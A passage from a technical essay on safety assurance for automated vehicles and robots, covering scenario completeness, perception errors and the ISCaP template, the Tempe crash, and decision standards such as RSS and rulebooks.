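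The yes-or-no states also leave out degree and timing. The table puts a robot that registers an object a tenth of a second before hitting it in the same column as one that registered the object from across the room, because both have a correct belief. It also has no place for a robot that detects the object but places it half a metre to the left of its true position.

This method is awkward even with two conditions. The blind-corner table from Osborne and colleagues names two, a blind corner and a static object in the path, but has only one true-or-false entry for the world and one for the robot's belief. Treating the conditions separately, with four options, would take 64 rows, and the published extract has 14. None of the 14 covers the main reason to worry about blind corners, which is that a robot may know about the corner but not about the object behind it.

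An analyst can use the guidewords to recover some of the information missing from the table. Applying "late" to the question "Is there an object in the path?" leads the analyst to consider late detection. In one of Guiochet's projects, on a factory robot with an arm, the analyst found a meaningful "late" deviation for 28 of the 91 messages between the robot and the worker. Timing problems are therefore common enough that a developer should not skip this step.

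*Targeting the Right Situations* (2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true, to describe the operating domain of mining drones. Engineers could then describe a tunnel as fairly dark, for example, instead of only dark or light. This allows them to test the most critical situations first, but it does not help with situations that nobody has described.

### How far the replies go

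Hawkins and colleagues suggest several ways to look for missing scenarios. One is to check that the list includes everything that systems in operation have encountered, using data from those systems. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) explains that this is not enough, because the data may not cover the whole operating domain. For example, if the operating domain includes snow but the data contain none, the list could include everything in the data and still have no scenarios with snow.

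Statistics can help show how much data is enough. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, use a neural network to sort motorway traffic into categories. They then assume that one unseen category exists and occurs at a given rate, and calculate how many scenarios they would need to record to be confident of having seen every category. In the simplest version of this calculation, if a kind of scenario makes up one in 10,000 of those on the road, a developer needs about 30,000 independent recordings for a 95% chance of capturing it at least once.

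The answer depends on the frequency assumed for an unseen category, which nobody can measure, and on what the data describe. Roßberg and colleagues sort scenarios by the positions and speeds of vehicles, so a mattress on the road would not form a category unless it changed how the vehicles moved.

Simulation can produce rare situations on demand. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, had one language model design obstacle layouts for a simulated robot and a second model criticise them. The program ran each layout 50 times. If the robot did badly, the first model produced similar layouts; otherwise, it tried something new. The robot failed and collided more often in the 512 layouts produced this way than in 512 random ones. The layout with the lowest score had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, and the robot collided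 89 times in 50 runs.

The simulations also showed that the robot could not tell when it was boxed in and sometimes pushed an obstacle out of the way. A developer whose decision table listed only "continue", "slow down", "change path" and "stop" might never have considered this behaviour.

However, the language model had only static obstacles and numbered floor tiles to arrange, so it could find new combinations of these but not other hazards, such as a wet floor. Its layouts covered less of the room than the random ones, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both. They acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage and that a simulation differs from the real world. They also note that SACE, which one of them (Rob Alexander) co-authored, encourages this kind of testing but gives little guidance on how to do it.

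People can think of things that are missing from both the data and the simulator, so Hawkins and colleagues also recommend independent review by someone suitably qualified. But *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that reviewers are poor at working through large numbers of combinations. In Guiochet's walking aid project, a workshop of robotics experts and a safety analyst found six of the 16 hazards that were eventually listed. They missed the possibility that a patient could fall without the alarm sounding, and that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. A later HAZOP found all 16, but the total of 16 came from the HAZOP itself, so it doesn't show that the HAZOP found every hazard. Guiochet says that no single technique can.

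Hawkins and colleagues therefore also ask for robust design, so that the system can cope with some situations its developers did not foresee. They usually mean redundancy, such as a second sensor of a different type that can detect a glass wall when the first does not. Two identical sensors would both miss the wall. Redundant sensors cannot correct a bad decision, though. If the developers never considered that the robot might push obstacles aside, a second sensor will help it detect the obstacles but will not stop it from pushing them. A low top speed and a weak motor would help more, because they limit the harm from any decision, including those nobody has thought of.

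## What it means to understand the surroundings well enough

The second premise is that the system's picture of the world is good enough for the decisions that depend on it. Sensors have finite resolution and software takes time to process each measurement, so the picture is always imprecise and slightly out of date. Developers therefore need a way to separate the errors that matter from those that don't.

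Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, call any output of a perception component that differs from the truth a misperception. Many misperceptions are harmless, but a misperception is hazardous when its kind and duration can lead to an unsafe action. For example, a well-designed car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic keeps waiting if its software misses an approaching car in a single frame (one round of sensor data, such as a camera image), but it turns into the approaching car's path if the software misses that car for long enough.

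Adequate understanding then means having no hazardous misperceptions. Nobody can show that a system has none, so in practice a safety case has to claim that they are rare enough to meet the acceptance criteria. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) uses a similar concept, the "hazardous internal system state", which also covers errors about the system itself, such as a car registering its brakes as working when they are not.

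Whether an error is hazardous depends on the rest of the system. A robot at walking pace can often miss an obstacle for a second without causing harm, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

### Accuracy, sensor reliability and prediction

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether a system understands its surroundings well enough, because errors of the same size can have very different effects. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. When the pendulum leans 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, the camera software can be wrong by 0.2 radians in either direction. If the software reports 0.4 radians, the motor still pushes the pendulum back towards the vertical. If it reports zero, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling.

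Corso and colleagues trained two networks on the same data, one to keep its errors small and the other to avoid risky errors as well. The first kept a pendulum upright for an average of 234 steps out of 500, and the second for 492. Their approach also reduced collision risk by up to 37% in a system that detects other aircraft by camera and climbs or descends to avoid them.

A system with reliable sensors can still misunderstand its surroundings. Molloy and McDermid report that complete camera failure is now rare, and that the available data point more often to mistakes in interpreting what the sensors recorded. In one of their examples, a Tesla interpreted the moon as an amber traffic light, a mistake that a more reliable camera would not have prevented.

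Understanding the surroundings includes forecasting what others will do. An adequate forecast covers every possibility that should change the decision, even if most of them never happen. Suppose that 97 of every 100 pedestrians at a certain kerb wait for the car to pass. Software that always forecasts "will wait" is right 97% of the time but endangers the other three pedestrians. If the software instead keeps both possibilities in its belief state, it will often prepare for a pedestrian to step out when none does, but this mostly just delays the car.

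### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a car's software misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the car hits the pedestrian only if the software misses them in ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten straight misses is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

Now suppose that one pedestrian in 10,000 has an appearance that the software never recognises, so it misses that person in all ten frames. The rate of total misses is then 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, about a billion times higher than the first figure, but the average miss rate per frame rises only from 5% to 5.01%. Halving the miss rate for everyone else would make the first figure about a thousand times smaller but would not change the 1 in 10,000.

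There are good reasons to expect a perception network to fail to recognise some road users. Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, argue that concepts define road users better than appearance does. A cyclist, for example, is someone who rides a wheeled vehicle under their own power. Most cyclists look similar, so a network can learn to recognise them from images, but someone on a very unusual cycle fits the concept without resembling those images. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that a network trained only on images of objects can never be perfectly accurate, however many examples it gets. The argument is weaker for models that also learn from text, and it doesn't establish how common the exceptions are. That depends partly on the training data, and a developer needs test evidence to put a limit on it.

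### The ISCaP template

A vehicle's safety case makes claims about crashes, but detector tests measure performance on individual images. Salay and colleagues illustrate this difference with two sample claims from an earlier template. One is that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

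Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), supplies the missing steps:

1. The top claim sets an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. It assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed.
2. The developer divides this limit, like a budget, among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. The developer reserves part of the budget for crashes that no pattern covers.
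3. For each pattern, the developer multiplies three probabilities: that the scenario arises, that the errors occur in it, and that they end in a crash. A further claim is that no other errors could cause a crash in that scenario.
4. The developer splits the probability of the errors by conditions that affect perception, such as lighting, rain or the colour of a car.
5. A formula called a linking expression relates the sequence of errors to errors in single frames.
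6. Tests on frames from the same scenario and condition provide the error rate for single frames. The developer adds a margin because the sample is finite.

The steps above the test results are deductive, so the doubt is concentrated in the evidence at the bottom, which a reviewer can examine.

The tests in step 6 use what Salay and colleagues call risk-aware metrics. These count only errors that belong to a hazardous pattern, whereas ordinary metrics count every deviation from the truth. For example, when a car is approaching a stopped vehicle, a risk-aware metric counts a failure to detect that vehicle but does not count a missed cyclist on the pavement. A detector therefore gets a separate score for each combination of scenario, condition and type of error, and the developer can see which combination contributes most to the risk.

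The reserve in step 2 is hard to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest using a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, which leaves 0.6% for everything else. They acknowledge that this assumes data on crashes caused by human drivers also apply to automated vehicles. Software might crash in situations that human drivers handle easily, and the list would not include those situations.

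### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues apply the template to PointPillars, a detector that uses lidar, on a public dataset of daytime driving in clear summer weather in Karlsruhe. In their scenario, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car and has to brake.

The first step is to work out how many missed detections of a stopped car would cause a crash. At the worst moment, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds is enough, which is five frames at ten frames a second. But the braking car also has a tracker, software that follows objects from frame to frame and drops one only after nine consecutive misses. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times. A comfortable stop from 40 km/h lasts 55 frames, so the question is how likely 14 or more misses are in 55 frames.

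| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with margin added | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
| Upper limit on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1 in 89,000 | 1 in 11,300 |

The total is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets this scenario at every intersection and that intersections are 500 metres apart, so the limit is one crash every 5,000 km. That rate would be far too high for a public road. The true rate could be much lower, because they also assume that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash.

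Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the total, although the detector missed a smaller share of frames in them than in other scenes. Their margin is large because the detector was tested on only 67 crowded frames. It missed three, but the true miss rate could be much higher than 4.5%. A developer who saw only the total might retrain the detector, when testing it on additional crowded scenes could reduce the limit at less cost.

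The biggest weakness is the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues recognise that this suits typical cars but not unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame too. If the detector missed one stopped car in 10,000 in every frame, that alone would double the total. They propose a separate linking expression for unusual cars, but a developer would then need to know how common such cars are.

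The figure of 14 also assumes that the tracker is already tracking the stopped car. If the detector has never detected the car, there is no track to maintain, and about 12 misses in a row from the start of the approach would make a crash unavoidable, according to the study's braking figures. That many misses in a row is extremely unlikely for an ordinary car but certain for one that the detector never recognises.

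ISCaP makes it easier to update a detector. After retraining, the developer has to repeat only the tests on frames and can recalculate the higher limits automatically. A change to the tracker or the brakes requires more work, because it alters the number of misses the car can tolerate.

Salay and Czarnecki (2022) build on this scheme to derive a classifier's requirements from the vehicle's. They also consider what the classifier should report when the class is uncertain. In their example, a person is walking beside a bicycle, and the classifier assigns a probability of 55% to cyclist, 40% to pedestrian and 5% to car. Reporting only the most likely class, cyclist, would be wrong. If the classifier instead reports "cyclist or pedestrian", the car can search for an action that is safe for both.

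This is safe at least 95% of the time if such an action exists and the classifier's probabilities match how often it is right. But the probabilities can match on average even when the classifier is confidently wrong about one rare kind of pedestrian.

### Guidewords for perception

ISCaP can limit the risk only from misperceptions that somebody has identified. Molloy and McDermid adapt the HAZOP guidewords to find them, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest a similar set in York's SACE guidance. The table shows the main guidewords, with examples from both sources and from the drone that misjudged its altitude.

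| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The system misses something relevant | A pedestrian partly hidden by another |
| More | It finds more things than are relevant | Joints in concrete that it takes for taxiway lines |
| As well as | It finds something that isn't there | A cloud that it takes for a crossing truck |
| Part of | It detects only part of something | Half of a lane that it recognises as road |
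| Other than | It assigns the wrong class | A pedestrian that it takes for a static object |
| Reverse | It gets a direction or sign wrong | A left-hand bend that it takes for a right-hand one |
| Late | It detects something too late to respond safely | A pedestrian it detects after the last chance to brake |
| Intermittent | Detection or classification comes and goes | Lane markings that vanish and reappear |
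| Erroneous but credible | The information is wrong but believable | The drone's altitude in an area of low pressure |

An analyst could treat "intermittent" as a special case of "no". Molloy and McDermid list it separately because experience with malfunctions persuaded them that analysts should consider it explicitly. In the stopped-car study, a detector that misses every other frame would not make the tracker lose the car, but in a system without a tracker, the same flicker could repeatedly interrupt the braking.

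Hawkins and colleagues suggest the phrase "erroneous but credible", which directs attention to errors that simple checks miss. If a sensor reports a negative distance to the vehicle ahead, software can reject the value as physically impossible. Even this check is worth specifying. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it failed to respond to impossible values. But if the sensor reports 40 metres when the true distance is 30, the value looks normal, and only a comparison with other information could expose the error.

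Molloy and McDermid apply their guidewords to a system that keeps a car in its lane. For each deviation, the analyst records the hazard, the situation, the consequences, the possible causes and any safety requirements. If the system underestimates the bend ahead ("less"), the car enters it too fast and may leave its lane. If it overestimates the bend ("more"), the car slows unnecessarily. On a motorway another vehicle might then cut into the gap ahead, and on a smaller road frustrated drivers might overtake.

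Failures can also be classified by where they begin. A sensor can stop working, deteriorate or malfunction. Perception software can overlook an object, detect it but discard it because it fits no class, assign it the wrong class, or report an object that doesn't exist. The system can then fail to combine its information into a coherent scene, for example when camera and radar data conflict or the visible road doesn't match the map. These conflicts are useful because the system can detect them while it is running.

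In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) extend the search to how engineers build a learned component. They studied an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock, analysing the whole system, the development of its detector and the detector's internal layers. An analyst can trace an erratic path to a misclassification, and the misclassification to images that people labelled wrongly. Their additional guidewords include "incapable", for data that nobody can label, and "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered.

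These methods still depend on the analysts' knowledge and imagination. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that some of their guidewords overlap and that they need feedback from people who use them. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page *3.1.2 Identifying understanding deviations* still lists its practical guidance as "To be determined".

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Its investigation also found serious weaknesses in how the vehicle understood its surroundings.

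According to the Board, the vehicle's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Molloy and McDermid write that it identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but the Board found that it never did.

The changes would have mattered less if the software had kept a record of where she had been, but as Molloy and McDermid explain, it discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. A system needs that history to tell that something is moving. A person walking at a normal pace covers only about 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is easy to confuse with measurement error, but nearly three metres in two seconds. Without that history, the software had to base its forecast largely on the latest class. At one point it predicted that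 she would travel along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road.

A stable classification might not have saved her either. The Board found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. Even if the software had recognised her as a pedestrian from the start, it might not have predicted that she would walk into the vehicle's path. Better sensors or a more accurate classifier would not have corrected this weakness, because it came from the specification.

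The crash is a hard case for any measure based on missed detections, because a test that counted only undetected objects would have recorded a success. ISCaP allows for other kinds of error, but the stopped-car study explicitly assumes that once the detector finds a car, the system will perceive everything else about it correctly. That assumption failed in Tempe. A developer using ISCaP would need a pattern for repeated reclassification, with a limit on how often it could happen before the car lost track of someone's movement.

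The guideword "intermittent" would prompt an analyst to ask what happens when an object's class keeps changing. To see the danger, the analyst would also have to know that the tracker deleted its history each time the class changed. The crash therefore supports Molloy and McDermid's view that analysts need to know the system's design to judge whether a deviation is hazardous. It isn't independent evidence that their method would have found the problem beforehand, because they use the crash to illustrate the method.

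### Predictive processing

A system can look for errors in its world model by checking the model against what it senses next, as Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) propose in *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems*. Perception software usually builds a world model from sensor data. In their design, the system also uses the model to predict the output of the sensors and of the software that interprets them, an approach called predictive processing.

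Suppose a stationary robot's model contains a cyclist 20 metres away, riding away at 5 metres per second. The model predicts that the cyclist will be 22.5 metres away half a second later. If the sensors then report 22.4 metres, the difference is small and the robot updates its model. If they report a parked car at 20 metres, or nothing, the difference is large and counts as a surprise. A higher-level part of the system then has to find the cause. If a sensor or its interpretation is at fault, the system should disregard the report or recover from the error. If the world has changed, perhaps because the cyclist has fallen, it should revise the model.

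Hawkins and colleagues recommend detecting faults with a similar comparison, between the state the sensors indicate and the state a model predicts. It suits intermittent errors well. If a pedestrian disappears from one frame, the system can flag the frame as a possible error before it removes the pedestrian from its model. In Tempe, the software could have treated each change in Herzberg's classification as a surprise, and so as a reason to keep her tracking history. Braking in time would still have depended on how the vehicle responded to the surprise.

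The main objection to predictive processing is that a consistent error causes no surprise. If the software never recognises a certain pedestrian, the model predicts an empty road and the software keeps reporting one, so the two agree even though both are wrong. Predictive processing is therefore good at catching independent misses, which were already very unlikely to occur ten times in a row, but it may do nothing about the one pedestrian in 10,000 whom the software never recognises.

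A system can compare its predictions with less processed sensor data. If a classifier doesn't recognise a pedestrian, the pedestrian's body still reflects laser light from a place where the model predicts open road, so the system can detect that something is there without identifying it. However, raw data also contain spray, dust and stray reflections. A system that treats all of these as mismatches may brake unnecessarily, but filtering them out may also remove the pedestrian.

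Another approach is to use different kinds of sensors. A second camera with the same software would agree with the first, but radar might not. Maps and physical limits can also contradict a picture that looks consistent from one moment to the next. For example, the drone in low pressure could compare the altitude from its barometer with the altitude from satellite positioning. But a map won't reveal a pedestrian, and two different sensors can still fail together in heavy rain.

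A third reply is that few errors stay consistent for long. As the car approaches, the pedestrian fills more of the image and the viewing angle changes, so the software may eventually recognise a person and register a surprise. But the surprise has to come early enough for the car to stop, which at 40 km/h, with the maximum braking in the stopped-car study, means at least 22 metres from the pedestrian.

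These replies reduce the number of consistent errors that go unnoticed, but a developer still has to estimate how many remain. More frames of ordinary pedestrians won't provide that estimate. A developer would need about 30,000 different examples to be reasonably sure of including even one pedestrian of the one-in-10,000 kind, and the same is true for an equally rare traffic scenario.

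## What makes a chosen action safe

The third premise is that the chosen action is safe if the system's model of its surroundings is accurate. Even a car with exact information about where everyone is and how fast they are moving still has to choose what to do, and its developer needs a standard for telling safe choices from unsafe ones. An action can obey traffic law, match the habits of good drivers or avoid a crash and still be unsafe, so none of these is a sufficient standard on its own.

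### Lucky, lawful and human-like actions

A car that tailgates for an hour without crashing has made unsafe choices the whole time. Collision counts don't reveal this because they cannot rank trajectories that all avoided a collision, as *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) points out.

A system that looks only a second or two ahead can also miss danger. Emergency braking systems typically act when the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, falls to between one and two seconds. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019) describes a car travelling at 10 metres per second behind another at 9.99. The gap shrinks by only a centimetre a second, so at a distance of 3 centimetres the time to collision is still three seconds and the system does not brake, even though the cars would collide if the driver ahead touched the brakes.

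A lawful action can be unsafe too. A green light gives a car priority, but if another car is stuck in the junction, driving on will cause a crash. Sometimes breaking a traffic rule is the safer choice. If a child runs into the road too close for the car to stop, and the oncoming lane is empty, the car can avoid hitting the child by crossing the solid centre line, even though this breaks a rule.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses another possible standard, a competent and careful human driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies a model of such a driver, which brakes harder as the risk grows, and checks the results against a formal safety rule. This comparison helps show whether an ordinary driver could have avoided a crash, but it doesn't show that the driver's behaviour was safe, since even careful people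 take time to react and can't look in every direction at once.

The strictest standard would allow only actions that no accident can follow. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls such actions absolutely safe and shows that they don't exist in traffic. A car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway can't stop all of them from hitting it, whatever it does. An action can therefore be considered safe only if we assume that other people stay within certain limits.

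### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues work at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five rules:

- Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
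- Do not insist on right of way when someone else fails to give it.
- Take care where the view is limited.
- Avoid every accident that you can avoid without causing another.

RSS turns these rules into definitions of a dangerous situation and of the proper response to it. For a car following another, the situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than a minimum distance d:

d = rt + ½at² + (r + at)² / (2b) − f² / (2c)

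If the result is negative, d is zero. The table defines the other symbols and gives example values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Speed of the rear car | 15 m/s | Belief state |
| f | Speed of the front car | 15 m/s | Belief state |
| t | Time the rear car takes to respond | 0.5 s | Rear car's design |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² | Rear car's design |
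| b | Braking that the rear car will at least achieve | 4 m/s² | Rear car's design and condition |
| c | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² | Assumption about someone else |

The formula covers the case where the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is accelerating. The rear car travels 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s in the half second before it responds. It then needs 16² / 8 = 32 metres to stop, so it covers 39.75 metres in all. The front car stops in 15² / 16 = 14.06 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of 39.75 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), that is a little over 1.7 seconds of driving.

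When the gap becomes too small, the proper response is to keep acceleration below a for at most t seconds, then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the one ahead. The car starts with a safe gap, and d is defined so that whenever the gap first becomes unsafe, there is enough room for the proper response. That response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, so the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. The car therefore doesn't have to predict what everyone will do for the rest of the journey.

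RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. A situation on an ordinary multi-lane road is dangerous only if both distances are too small. The car checks each neighbour separately and applies the strictest resulting limit. The proper response does not depend on how the car normally chooses its actions, so it also works with a policy learned by trial and error.

A computer has checked part of the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the lengthwise rules in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that cars following them do not collide. It then derives program code from the model in steps that preserve the proof.

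### What the formula assumes about other people

The front car's hardest braking, c, is the only number in the table that describes another person's future behaviour, and the rear car cannot measure it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list influences on it, including replacement brakes, different tyres and the strength of the driver's leg. They add that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, or about 9.8 m/s². Some ordinary cars could therefore brake harder than the example value of 8 m/s².

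The next table shows what happens if the rear car keeps a gap of 25.7 metres and one assumption fails. In each case, the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes no harder than the formula requires.

| What happens | Gap needed | Speed of impact |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 25.7 m | No impact |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m | 17 km/h |
| The front car hits a wall and stops at once | 39.8 m | 38 km/h |
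| The rear car's own brakes achieve only 3 m/s² | 36.4 m | 29 km/h |

In the middle two cases, a rear car that could brake at 8 m/s² would stop in time, and the fifth RSS rule would require it to try. But the proof no longer guarantees that the car can stop in time, because it covers only front cars that stay within the limit.

If a developer chose a very high value for c, the car would have to keep its distance as though every vehicle ahead were already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

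IEEE 2846, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model has to consider in a set of scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) introduces the standard with the example of a driver passing a pedestrian. The pedestrian could leap into the road at any moment, but most drivers consider only what their experience suggests is reasonably foreseeable. RSS is one safety model that can use these assumptions.

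IEEE's (2024) companion practice covers how to find values for these assumptions, update them as a scenario unfolds and validate them. IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* states that following the practice does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. A safety case that relies on RSS therefore needs its own evidence for each value, such as measurements of how hard drivers brake on roads in the operating domain.

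The formula can also miss a collision that happens before the two cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. Suppose both travel at 15 m/s and the rear car has the better brakes, with b at 8 and c at 4. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car is still accelerating while the front car slows down, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid a collision. The original proof is valid because it assumes that the front car can brake harder, but a developer who entered realistic figures for a heavy lorry ahead could violate that assumption. Koopman and colleagues found this problem in a joint project with Intel, Mobileye's parent company, and supply an extended formula.

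### Checking an agent's decisions

RSS works because a car can nearly always brake. An insulin pump has no equivalent of braking, and many of a robot's choices, such as whether to abandon a search, don't depend on distance. For choices like these, engineers can write the decision-making part as a rational agent and check its program. A rational agent has explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and each plan has a list of beliefs the agent must hold before using it.

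In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) verify autonomous agents by model checking, in which a tool explores every possible run of a program and tests a logical property on each. They prove that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, rather than that nothing bad ever happens.

One example is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried under rubble. Researchers proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. For the proof, they replaced the outside world with a source of random inputs. Whenever the robot consults its sensors, it either sees a person or does not, and the verification tool checks both possibilities. The result therefore holds for every sequence of these inputs, including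 sequences that would never occur in a real building.

The property also holds if the inputs are false. If a person is under the rubble but the robot's broken sensor never detects anyone, the robot visits all nine squares, believes the area is empty and leaves, which still satisfies the property. To prove that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions: the sensors are right, the motors take the robot where it believes it is, and the person stays still. They consider it an advantage that the theorem states these assumptions explicitly. In a safety case, each would become a claim that needs its own evidence.

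Model checking found errors in a program for controlling satellites after tests in simulation and on laboratory hardware had missed them. The model checker explored cases where information changed very quickly, such as a thruster that failed again just after a repair, or one that failed after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. The engineers added plans to handle these cases.

The number of cases grows quickly, though. With no thruster failures, a check covered 33 states and took ten seconds. When any of the three thrusters could fail, another check covered 16,609 states and took over an hour. For one property, Dennis and colleagues had to leave out failures of two of the thrusters. "All inputs" therefore means all combinations of the inputs that the engineers included. Dennis and colleagues also assumed that the agent reasons instantly, so its inputs change only when it acts.

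Engineers have since applied the method to robots at nuclear sites. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built an agent that monitors an inspection robot and stops the robot when the agent detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They verified the agent by model checking, verified its connection to the robot's other software with a second tool, and tested the combined system in simulation and in a laboratory. They did not verify the processing of sensor data or the safety of the complete system.

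Their requirement also shows why the choice of property matters. The check establishes that the agent orders the robot to stop, but not that the robot has enough room to stop. Even if it responds instantly, a robot that slows by 1 metre per second every second can stop within 5 centimetres only from a speed of about 0.3 metres per second or less. A complete argument would combine the proof about the agent with a calculation of the robot's motion, much like the one in RSS.

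People who know the site may be better able than programmers to notice that a property is too weak. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which recommends rational agents for the same kind of work, suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language so that these people can compare them with their needs. It also notes that the tool checks the same code that the agent will run. This would not be possible for a neural network, which has no readable plans.

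### When rules conflict

In the example of the child, the rule to stay in lane conflicts with the duty not to hit anyone. Streetsblog USA's *Will U.S. DOT's Self-Driving Car Rules Make Streets Safer* (2016) quotes a policy in which US federal regulators expected conflicts between safety, mobility and legality, and wanted developers to resolve them transparently, with input from drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

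One way to choose a safe action is to rank the rules it might break. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method that the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains how to compare two trajectories under a complete ranking. The car finds the most important rule that each trajectory breaks and prefers the trajectory whose rule has lower priority. If the priorities are the same, it chooses the smaller violation, and if the violations are equal too, it moves on to less important rules. For example, if "keep clear of pedestrians" ranks above "stay in lane", the car will cross the lane line to avoid hitting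 a child.

A strict ranking can give odd results in calmer situations. Suppose a worker is repairing a drain at the edge of the lane, the oncoming lane is empty, and "reach the destination" ranks below "stay in lane". The car will not squeeze past the worker or cross the line, because no amount of delay outweighs even a brief crossing, so it waits until the worker leaves. If the developer swaps the two lower rules, the car passes the worker sensibly but may also cross solid lines to get round a queue.

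The designers reply that a rulebook can be extended. Censi and colleagues identify which changes preserve the priorities already set, so a developer could add a rule for lanes that have been blocked for some time. Someone still has to think of that rule, and the quality of the ranking depends on the judgement of the people who set it.

RSS avoids some conflicts between requirements by imposing fewer of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, but left this out because the car might also need to brake for the one in front. This keeps their proof simple, but it means RSS doesn't require a car to help prevent an imminent collision from behind.

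### Caution that creates hazards

Rules that protect against every possibility can make a car dangerous to drive behind. A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, as in the roundabout example, and an excessive gap is also a problem. If a developer set the car's own braking at 1 m/s² to allow for ice, the formula would require a gap of about 122 metres at 54 km/h. Other drivers would move into that space, and the car would have to brake again each time.

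People may also learn to take advantage of a cautious car. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that pedestrians will cross wherever they like, cyclists will stop checking before they merge, and delivery drivers will double-park in front of robotaxis. This is a forecast, but it identifies a real weakness in assumptions about other people, who may change their behaviour once they know how the car behaves.

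For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made usefulness one of their goals for RSS. They argue that a good driver prepares for events that are unexpected but reasonable and ignores unreasonable ones. They also propose braking early and gently, which gives the driver behind more time to react than a sudden stop does. But physics cannot determine how much caution is reasonable. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving and forbidding aggressive driving, and points out that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

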